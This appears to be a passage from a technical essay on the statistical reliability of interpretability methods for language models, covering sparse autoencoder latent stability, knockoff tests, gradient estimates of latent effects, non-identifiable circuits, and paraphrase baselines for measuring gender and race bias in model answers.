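Other tests do find a difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used latents to match items that mean the same thing in different collections. Trained latents scored 0.89 on anatomical terms, compared with 0.79 for a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity. For Python code, the difference was only 0.014. Training helps in these tasks, but a better score does not prove that any individual latent is a unit of the network's own computation. The poor recovery of planted features is a reason to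 doubt that many latents are such units.

### The same features from different starts

If a latent reflects something in the network, an autoencoder that starts from different random weights should find it too. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, varying only the starting weights. They counted a latent as found again if another autoencoder had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of the 16,384 latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Even with ten times as much training, about 8% remained this unstable.

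According to Chanin, an earlier study by Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of features were shared between runs. Such figures depend heavily on the model, the design and the rule for matching latents. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 81% of an older design's latents were stable and almost none were unstable, but the design reconstructed activations less accurately.

Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often. Descriptions of stable latents more often concerned phrases or grammar, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, while those of unstable latents more often concerned spelling, such as words that contain "cran".

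Unstable latents are not necessarily noise, because an autoencoder can find a real region of activity and divide it up arbitrarily. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in synthetic activations, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. No pair of directions in a plane is favoured over another, so two runs can choose different directions and still find the same plane. In GPT-2 too, the unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same region of the activation space.

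When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the autoencoders could still get high description scores, but a much smaller share of their latents was stable. One possible reason is that most latents in a random network follow single tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so 16,384 latents cannot cover them all, and each run may cover a different subset.

The stable latents are also evidence against the idea that directions stay close to their random starting points. From a typical starting point, a direction has to turn by about 44 degrees to reach a cosine of 0.7 with a given latent from another run, but the soft-frozen decoder lets it turn by only 37. GPT-2 is a different model from Gemma, so this does not settle what happened in Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders.

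A latent's reappearance across autoencoders is better evidence than a readable description, but all 96 autoencoders were trained on the same web texts. A latent for a legal notice that happened to be on thousands of those pages would reappear as reliably as one for a concept GPT-2 uses everywhere.

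## Choosing the internal features behind a behaviour

A latent that reappears in every autoencoder may still have nothing to do with the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. To find the latents behind a behaviour, researchers usually run many texts through the model and rank thousands of latents by how closely their activity tracks the behaviour. They keep the highest-ranked latents and often switch them off or turn them up to try to change what the model does. Some of the associations may be false, and even a latent with a true association may have no effect on the model's output.

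### Why latents need a different test

False associations are harder to count here than in the psychologist's list of words, because latents overlap. Suppose latent A responds to insults and is correlated with negative film reviews, while latent B responds to exclamation marks. If insulting reviews contain many exclamation marks, B will be correlated with negative reviews too. A test of B alone will find a real association, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure will keep it, even though B adds no information beyond A.

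A regression can test each latent while holding the others constant, but its p-values become unreliable with many variables. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, simulated logistic regressions, which predict a yes-or-no outcome, with 200 variables and 500 observations. A variable unrelated to the outcome had a p-value below 0.05 between 17% and 19% of the time. In one setting, its p-value was below 0.001 more than 20 times as often as it should have been.

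The knockoff method avoids p-values by giving each latent an artificial copy that serves as its null model. A program generates the copies without using the outcome, so they contain no information about it beyond what the original latents contain. The copies must also preserve the correlations among the latents, so that swapping any latent with its copy leaves the joint distribution of latents and copies unchanged. Barber and Candès introduced the method in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), and Candès and colleagues extended it to problems with more variables than observations.

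The copy of B must therefore be as strongly correlated with A as B is. It will then track negative reviews for the same indirect reason that B does, so comparing the two is fair. Shuffling B's values among the reviews would not work, because the shuffled values would have no correlation with A. B would then track negative reviews more closely than its copy merely because B is correlated with A. Barber and Candès warned that shuffled copies can lead to extremely poor control of false discoveries.

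### The statistic W and its threshold

The researcher next fits a single model that predicts the outcome from all the latents and all the copies. If β is a latent's coefficient and β̃ is its copy's, the latent's score is

W = |β| − |β̃|.

A large positive W means that the model relied much more on the latent than on its copy. If the latent adds no information, it and its copy are interchangeable, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. This holds only if the fitting treats originals and copies alike. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) points out that this condition fails if researchers take the shortcut of measuring how an existing model's performance changes when a copy replaces an original.

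The coin tosses make it possible to estimate the number of false findings. If three latents have a W of −0.2 or less, about three uninformative latents probably have a W of 0.2 or more. The version of the method called knockoff+ picks the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is again the tolerated false discovery rate. With 40 latents at or above 0.2 and three at or below −0.2, the estimate is 4/40, or 10%. The added 1 makes the estimate slightly pessimistic, which the proof requires. It also means that at q = 0.1 the procedure selects either at least ten latents or none.

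### 129 latents for sentiment

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, using the 512 most active of the autoencoder's 32,768 latents. The outcome was whether people had labelled each of 4,096 sentences from film reviews positive or negative. With q at 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. At most 11 latents can have had a W of −0.158 or less, because (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and a twelfth would have raised the ratio to 10.1%, above the 10% limit.

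Enkhbayar concluded that about 25% of the 512 latents encode information about sentiment and that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the other 75% does not follow, because the procedure limits how many uninformative latents it selects, not how many informative ones it misses. The study's figures suggest that it missed some. W was positive for 332 latents and zero or negative for 180. If uninformative latents are equally likely to fall in either group, at most about 180 of the 332 are uninformative, which leaves roughly 150 informative ones, give or take 20, and there may be more. The 129 selected latents probably include only about 117 informative ones, since the procedure estimates that up to 12 are false.

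The way Enkhbayar generated the copies could explain such misses. The method uses a single number to limit how far every copy can differ from its original, and the most redundant combination of latents determines that number. With just two latents correlated at 0.9, each copy has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original, and if the latents are correlated at 0.99, that minimum rises to 0.98. Candès and colleagues warned that with many variables the copies become nearly indistinguishable from the originals, so the method has very little power.

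A latent can also fail the test because it is redundant. The null hypothesis is that the latent adds no information about the outcome once all the other latents are known. If two latents respond to the same negative words, this could be true of both, even though each tracks sentiment well. Janson (2019), in *Model-X Knockoffs*, says that asking which of two nearly identical variables matters is the wrong question, and recommends testing them as a group. Some of the 383 latents that Enkhbayar's procedure did not select may be good detectors of sentiment that closely resemble others among the 512.

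Enkhbayar also described latents with a strongly negative W as "actively misleading", although about half of all uninformative latents should have a negative W by chance. The method relies on this to estimate the number of false findings.

Two other figures in the study are weaker evidence than they seem. The average W of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, which Enkhbayar compared with a usual standard of two to three. But the procedure selected these latents because their W was high. Even if all 512 values were normally distributed noise, the top quarter would average about twice the size of the rest. The other figure, the classifier's 77.4% accuracy, was measured on the sentences used to fit it. With 512 latents and 512 copies as inputs, a linear classifier could fit 4,096 randomly labelled sentences with around 70% accuracy. Enkhbayar's classifier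 had a penalty that reduces this kind of overfitting, but only a test on new sentences would show by how much.

### What the 10% guarantee covers

A false discovery rate is the average share of false positives over repetitions of the analysis, here with new sentences and new random copies. It doesn't limit the share in any single list, so researchers can't use it to claim, as Enkhbayar says they can, that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". Enkhbayar used a single random seed, and another set of copies would probably have produced a somewhat different list.

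The guarantee also requires copies that match the true distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar wrote that the method makes no assumption of normality, but generated the copies from a normal distribution with the latents' estimated covariances. This is a poor match for sparse latents. One of the ten latents with the highest W was active on only 5% of the sentences, whereas a normal copy is almost never exactly zero. The original and its copy are then not interchangeable, so a latent unrelated to the behaviour may not be equally likely to have a positive or negative W.

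How much this matters is unclear. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018), in *Deep Knockoffs*, wrote that normal copies often work well in practice but do not guarantee the error rate. *Rejoinder* (2019), a reply to comments on the use of knockoffs in genetics, describes the method as usually but not always robust. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, proved that how much the false discovery rate can rise depends on how badly the copies misrepresent each variable's distribution given the others. They also pointed to cases where normal copies failed because the variables sometimes took extreme values, as sparse latents do.

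Researchers could check this by keeping the real activations and inventing labels that depend on, say, 50 chosen latents. Any other latent the procedure selects would be a false finding. Repeating this many times would show whether the average share of false findings among the selected latents stays below 10%. Enkhbayar did not report such a test.

Even a perfect list would show only which latents carry information about the labels, not whether Pythia uses that information. Latents from an untrained network might pass the same test, as the probes of Méloux and colleagues did. Enkhbayar acknowledged that the selected latents need not be causally important and suggested combining knockoffs with interventions.

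### Why observation leaves the effect open

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) examined whether latents associated with a model's output also change it. They tested GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B on eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers. Their outcome measure was the log probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

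Observed activations provably cannot, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. Someone who has recorded the altitude along a path cannot tell whether the ground to the left rises or falls. Similarly, ordinary prompts show how a model's output varies across the combinations of activations that those prompts produce, but switching off one latent usually creates a combination that none of them produced.

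The simplest case has two prompts with activations x₁ and x₂. Let F(x) be the model's output for activations x, and let v be a direction of length 1 at right angles to the line between x₁ and x₂. Now consider a different model whose output is

F(x) + t v·(x − x₁).

The added term is zero at both prompts, so the two models produce identical records. But moving the activations a distance ε along v changes the second model's output by an extra εt, and t can be any number. The records are therefore consistent with an intervention that raises the output, lowers it or leaves it unchanged, and no correlation, p-value or probe computed from them can distinguish these cases.

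Guo and colleagues compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length, which left at most eleven in a group. Eleven prompts can vary in at most ten directions, out of thousands. For a typical latent, more than 99.9% of the change made by an intervention lay outside those ten. Larger groups would cover more directions and so narrow down which features could be behind the behaviour. But if two latents are nearly always active together, even a very large collection of prompts contains little evidence about what would happen if only one changed.

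### The latents behind "Turkish"

Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues ranked latents for tasks of this kind with a method that allows for correlations between latents, and 39 remained after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero raised the probability only to 0.353, while setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403. The 23rd latent had therefore been lowering the probability of the correct answer. Removing the top-ranked latent had less effect on the probability than removing the 23rd, even though it changed the activations four times as much.

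They chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that favoured cases where the ranking did badly, so it only illustrates the problem. The same 23rd latent had a much smaller effect on two similar prompts, raising the probability of "Arabic" for Lebanon by 1.4 percentage points and that of "Italian" for Italy by 0.7.

Anyone with access to the model can estimate a latent's effect better than the records allow. A standard calculation called a backward pass gives the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if each activation changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the intended change in the activations estimates the effect. For "Turkish", the estimates on a standardised scale were 0.012 for the top-ranked latent and 0.224 for the 23rd. The actual effects were 0.015 and 0.201.

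Guo and colleagues then tested thousands of latent-prompt pairs by switching off one latent at a time. They compared the gradient estimates with predictions from a linear probe that had learned from other prompts how the output varies with the latent's direction.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with actual effect, gradient | Correlation with actual effect, probe |
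|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe appears to do worse than chance at predicting signs because a prediction of no change counts as a wrong sign. It read only the last position in the prompt, so it predicted no change whenever the latent was inactive there, even if the latent was active on an earlier word. In a separate comparison, the probe's sign matched that of the average gradient estimate for about two-thirds of the latents where neither value was negligible. Where the signs matched, the probe typically overstated the effect by a factor of 7 to 11. Probes that averaged over all positions rarely predicted no change, but they still exaggerated the effects and often had the opposite sign from the gradient estimate.

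### Limits of a gradient estimate

The gradient gives a first-order estimate of the effect of removing a latent, which assumes that the output keeps changing at its current rate. Suppose the output equals the square of the latent's activity, and the activity is 2. The gradient is 4, so the estimated effect of removing the latent is −8, but the actual effect is −4. If the output has levelled off, the estimate may be close to zero even though removing the latent would change the output a lot. The estimate can also miss a backup, another part of the network that supplies the answer only once the latent is gone.

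The gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny change, so a good match is almost guaranteed for very small changes, and larger ones are a harder test. Guo and colleagues shifted the activations along each selected latent's direction by as much as the latent's highest observed activity. For 4% to 24% of the latents, depending on the model, the average effect per unit of change then differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size. At five times that distance, the share rose to between 65% and 74%. A researcher who plans to turn a latent up strongly therefore has to measure the effect directly.

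Even so, gradients were much better at picking out influential latents. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked which of the selected latents had the strongest effect when shifted by its highest observed activity. The gradient ranked that latent first in 16 cases, the original ranking in three and the probe in one. Random choice would have picked it in about three.

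Chance is again a problem, because the largest of thousands of gradient estimates may be large partly because of the particular prompts used. Guo and colleagues therefore chose sets of up to ten latents on some prompts and switched them off on others. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the method behind the "Turkish" ranking in 23 of the 28, but not on average for Gemma-2-2B, and the overall advantage over that method could be due to which tasks were included.

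This comparison favours the gradient somewhat, because only the gradient sets were chosen to maximise the effect being measured. It also counts any change in the answer's probability, up or down, as an effect, so a latent could do well because removing it disrupts the model's answers to everything. To test whether a latent matters specifically for naming languages, a researcher would also have to remove it on unrelated prompts.

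## Incompatible circuits for one behaviour

Switching off latents one at a time shows how much each one affects the output, but not how the parts of a model work together. To explain that, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that carries out a particular behaviour. A claim about a circuit says where the computation happens and what each component contributes. Researchers usually test such a claim by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking that it still gives the model's answers. However, one model can contain several very different circuits that all pass this test.

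### A circuit for naming the recipient

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They measured performance by subtracting the model's score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

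GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Wang and colleagues attributed most of this behaviour to 26 of them. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this information to steer a last group, the name movers, away from "John", so that they copy the remaining name to the output.

Researchers test such claims with two kinds of intervention, ablation and patching. Ablation removes a component's contribution, and if the behaviour disappears, the component was necessary. The crudest version sets the component's activations to zero, but later components may depend on those activations being at their usual level. Wang and colleagues instead used the average activations from sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which removes the repeated name as a clue but keeps the grammar. Patching copies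 activations from a run on one input into a run on another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it as a test of sufficiency. If activations from the sentence about Mary produce the answer "Mary" in a run on a sentence about other people, they contained enough information to produce that answer.

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues patched one route through the network at a time. They began with the heads that affect the output directly, then traced back to the heads that affect those. With all other heads ablated, the circuit's score difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's performance. This closeness is called faithfulness. They left the layers between the heads switched on, and the model cannot do the task without those layers.

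The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, mentioning Mary twice should cause errors. An extra sentence about Mary raised the error rate from under 1% to 23%, while an extra sentence about John did not raise it.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Faithfulness could not be used to determine whether these backup heads belonged in the circuit, because a smaller circuit without them came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did.

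Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. Removing the same heads from both the circuit and the model should leave the two performing alike. It did when the heads were chosen at random, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left a gap in performance of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned such criteria into statistical tests. The three strictest tests each have a null hypothesis that describes an ideal circuit:

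- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model are equally likely to score higher than the other, to within ten percentage points.
- Independence: after the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains are unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing a randomly added one, at least 90% of the time.

A circuit passes if the data give no significant evidence against the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues tested two circuits that other researchers had built into small networks and four that researchers had discovered in trained networks. One of the four is the indirect-object circuit. Of the other three, one continues a repeated sequence, one predicts the next variable name in a description of computer code, and one completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

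| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built-in circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Variable name | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits that failed everything are the two from GPT-2 small. The other discovered circuits come from toy models.

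Passing is weak evidence, because any circuit would pass a test with too little data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a flaw. A failure can also be less serious than it seems. The equivalence test counts how often the model outscores the circuit, not by how much, so a circuit that scored slightly lower on every sentence would fail.

Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the circuits with random ones. Their null hypothesis was that the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than even random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, so they are not chance findings. But both contained many unnecessary connections, since removing about 20% of them from the indirect-object circuit, or half from the later-year circuit, barely affected faithfulness.

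A similar test checked whether removing a discovered circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. However, with one way of disabling connections, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than disabling the entire model, so the amount of damage is a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

### Two pathways, each sufficient

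Even if a circuit beats random circuits, a different circuit may do equally well. In the dead salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X.

Ablation here sets a component to 0. If we ablate B, A still produces the right output, and vice versa. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are therefore all perfectly faithful. Preferring smaller circuits rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. No reasonable preference can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the system unchanged.

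Forcing one component to 1 while the input is 0 does help, because intervening on a component outside a circuit doesn't change that circuit's prediction.

| | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the full system in every column, but the preference for small circuits had eliminated it.

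An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence fits only that explanation, up to harmless differences such as renaming A and B. Méloux and colleagues make this precise by specifying the questions a researcher asks of the system, the explanations allowed, and a measure of error. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(system's answer to q, e's answer to q),

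where D measures how far apart two answers are. The task is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest L. When some explanation answers everything correctly, adding questions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations.

Held-out data tends to expose a chance finding, but it would not help here. A billion more ordinary inputs would all be 0 or 1, and {A} and {B} would get every one right. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not help either. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used would work, because removing A from the full system changes nothing, while removing it from {A} leaves nothing. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

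### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a trained network, using networks small enough to search completely. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits within it that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. When they interpreted each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, a circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

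Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the network. XOR can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these have different intermediate steps. An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses a given algorithm. The researcher runs the network on one input but replaces the activations thought to hold an intermediate step with those from another input. If the network uses the algorithm, its output should match the algorithm's output after the same replacement. The researchers tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to parts of the network with a perfect score. These included matches for both algorithms, so even intervening on the network did not single one out.

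These counts probably exaggerate the problem for realistic tasks. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few cases where two explanations could differ. The 85 circuits also did not have to be minimal, so some may contain another of the circuits plus extra connections. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

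As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, however, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

An interchange intervention requires a map that locates each intermediate step in the activations. The simplest map assigns each step to particular units, but most studies use a linear map, which assigns each step to directions in activation space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when the map can be arbitrarily complex.

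Under fairly mild assumptions, a flexible enough map can provably match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that performs the task. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The map can then recognise the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm's steps itself, and pick new activations that make the network give the required output, so the researcher attributes the map's computation to the network.

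Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for naming the indirect object to untrained Pythia models, which could not do the task. Using small reversible neural networks as maps, they reached 100% accuracy on held-out tests. With linear maps, the match in the 410-million-parameter model came close to perfect only after full training.

The flexible probes that Hewitt and Liang studied had the same weakness. Allowing only linear maps prevents the trivial result but assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks do not always do so. A perfect score therefore means little unless we know how flexible the map was and how well it scores on an untrained network.

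### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for a second circuit that avoids the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 by penalising connections that the first circuit used. They found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit favoured the right name in every test sentence. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, compared with about 46 expected for two random sets of the same sizes.

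Chen and colleagues concluded that the two mechanisms coexist in the normal model. This conclusion is less certain than the scores make it seem, because the search picked connections that work in isolation and may have assembled a circuit that the intact model does not use. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. An independent second circuit should have kept working. Running the same search on a GPT-2 with random weights would show how easily the search can produce a circuit in a model that has learned nothing.

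Circuits with different connections may also perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that required copying the next item of a repeated sequence. They varied how common the sequence's words or word pieces were. The circuits for rare and common items looked different, but the connections specific to one group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models trained to follow two separate rules. Chen and colleagues' two circuits share no such large core, but they too could run one algorithm over different connections, in which case they would differ only in where the computation happens.

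Some disagreement between circuits is ordinary noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated a standard circuit search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, for three tasks and three models. On average, two circuits for the same task and model shared 56% of their combined connections. The choice of settings could matter even more. For the later-year task in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, two reasonable configurations gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three.

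Those two circuits each disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the inputs, so they are competing approximations of its behaviour. Méloux and colleagues note that such instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, because limited data or the shortcuts used to estimate effects may cause part of the instability. They recommend reporting how much circuits overlap across resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

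### When an average hides different circuits

Another part of the variation comes from the inputs. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection exactly, it typically varied between sentences by about half its average size. Circuit searches usually report only the average. Suppose ablating a head lowers the score by 2 points in half the sentences and does nothing in the rest. The average drop is 1 point, so the head seems moderately important to the whole task.

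*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a latent that seemed important for naming indirect objects in general but was involved only when the names came in one order, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The note also reports that steering a model towards support for gun rights raised the average smoothly, although a significant fraction of the examples moved in the opposite direction.

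Such differences seem to be common. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for a separate circuit for each variant of a task. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs.

Finer-grained circuits are not necessarily better. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components were similar from one example to the next, but ablating one task's circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but changed from example to example.

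Unlike the tie between {A} and {B}, this illusion can disappear when researchers look at ordinary inputs more closely, by reporting the spread of effects and analysing variants separately. But they need a reason for the variants they choose, because repeatedly dividing the data until the effects look uniform is another large search.

### Better interventions, usefulness or simplicity

A realist holds that a network runs one algorithm and that better interventions will single it out. The two-pathway example supports this hope, and researchers can intervene on a neural network far more freely than on a brain. But the number of possible interventions grows very quickly with the number of components. Even 26 heads can be ablated in about 67 million combinations, not counting the choice of values to give them. As the dead salmon paper points out, a realist also needs identifiability, since otherwise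 the evidence cannot show which algorithm the network runs.

A pragmatist can accept several explanations if each is good enough for its purpose. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The purpose has to be clear, though. Either {A} or {B} is enough to predict the output for ordinary inputs, but an engineer who relied on {A} and removed A to stop the behaviour would find that it continued through B.

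Others would choose the simplest explanation that fits. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their small networks, and they doubted that an explanation should be rejected for an entirely different one just because it used one more unit. In GPT-2, Chen and colleagues found a circuit for the indirect-object task with only three connections. None of the three was essential, since they could remove any one of them and still find another circuit that performed the task well.

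## Claims that a model relies on an irrelevant cue

Researchers can also change one detail of a model's input and check whether its answer changes, without examining the model's internals. If a model gives a different diagnosis when "he" becomes "she" in a patient's description, it seems to rely on the patient's gender. Many reports of bias in language models are based on tests like this. But models also change their answers after trivial edits, such as rewording a sentence, so a changed answer may have little to do with gender.

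### Swapping the patient's gender

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) examined this problem using 919 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Each question asked for a diagnosis, and the patient's gender was clinically irrelevant. When they swapped all the gendered words, a model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. When they instead kept the original gender and had another model paraphrase one randomly chosen sentence in each question, the first model changed its answer to 14.1%.

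The paraphrases serve as a null model, like the random networks used to check probes. Each paraphrase changed about as much of the text as the gender swap did, because heavier rewording changes more answers. On one medical question about whether patients could manage at home, rewording 5% of the text changed 6% of a model's answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%. A paraphrase that changes too much text could therefore hide an effect of gender, while one that changes too little could make an effect appear where there is none.

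Both edits start from the same question, so the comparison can be paired. Yang and colleagues don't report how many questions changed under both edits, but 67 would fit their other figures fairly well:

| | Changed by paraphrase | Not changed by paraphrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed by gender swap | 67 | 70 | 137 |
| Not changed by gender swap | 63 | 719 | 782 |
| Total | 130 | 789 | 919 |

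Only the 133 questions whose answers changed under one edit but not the other help to compare the effects of the two edits. If gender mattered no more than wording, each of these questions would be like a fair coin toss, and 133 tosses give 70 or more heads about 30% of the time. Yang and colleagues instead used a bootstrap test, which redraws the 919 questions at random, with repeats allowed, 10,000 times. In 27% of the redrawn sets, the gender swap changed no more answers than the paraphrase did.

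For each question, they also measured how far each edit shifted the probabilities the model gave to each answer, since a fall from 95% to 85% is a real change even if the answer stays the same. They then tested whether the gender swap caused larger shifts on average. For this model, the difference was not significant.

The paper's abstract mentions only this model, but a larger one with 70 billion parameters gave a different result. It changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, with a p-value of 0.038. The test on probabilities gave a p-value of 0.016. Neither result would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four tests, so this is weak evidence of a small effect, a difference of about 13 questions in 919.

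### Why finding no difference is not enough

The test on the smaller model could easily have missed a real effect. Given the table's numbers, the gender swap would have needed to beat rewording by about 77 to 56 to be significant. If gender changed the answers to an extra 2% of questions, the test would miss this about half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.7 to 3.2 percentage points, so gender could be changing the diagnosis of one patient in thirty beyond what rewording does.

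The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning of some questions. In one example from another dataset, a "somewhat intense" ache became a "fairly intense" one, which a doctor might take more seriously. Such changes raise the baseline and make a real effect harder to detect. Yang and colleagues therefore say that a null result means only that the effect is indistinguishable from the baseline.

A more basic limitation is that counting changed answers ignores the direction of the changes. Suppose rewording a case makes the diagnosis more serious as often as less serious, while changing the patient from a man to a woman only ever makes it less serious. The two edits could change the same number of answers, even though the model would be badly biased.

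In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of emergency patients, using 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating most often, in 43.8% of pairs, but it rated the man less urgent slightly more often than the woman. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. General sensitivity to wording would not obviously favour one gender, so it is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's ratio.

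The same limitation weakens another of Yang and colleagues' findings. They reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of decisions, such as whether to grant a request, about people whose age, race or gender varies. On average, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a "yes" from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by 1.00, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. Yet none of the 14 demographic changes they tested had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase. These tests measured only how much the answer shifted, so they could miss a consistent preference if changing race always shifted it in one direction and paraphrases shifted it in both.

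When they did test direction, they found a clear bias. They asked models whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, far more than chance would explain. But this hardly affected the models' decisions on this task. The models were usually so confident that the gender swap changed less than one percentage point more answers than the paraphrase did.

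To show that a bias is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a difference too small to matter and check whether the data rule out anything larger. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) applied this test to 17 models that assessed patients of four races and two sexes. Every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. This is good evidence that the models' pain ratings did not depend much on race or sex in these cases. The evidence on opioids was weaker, because one of the two experiments could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended them.

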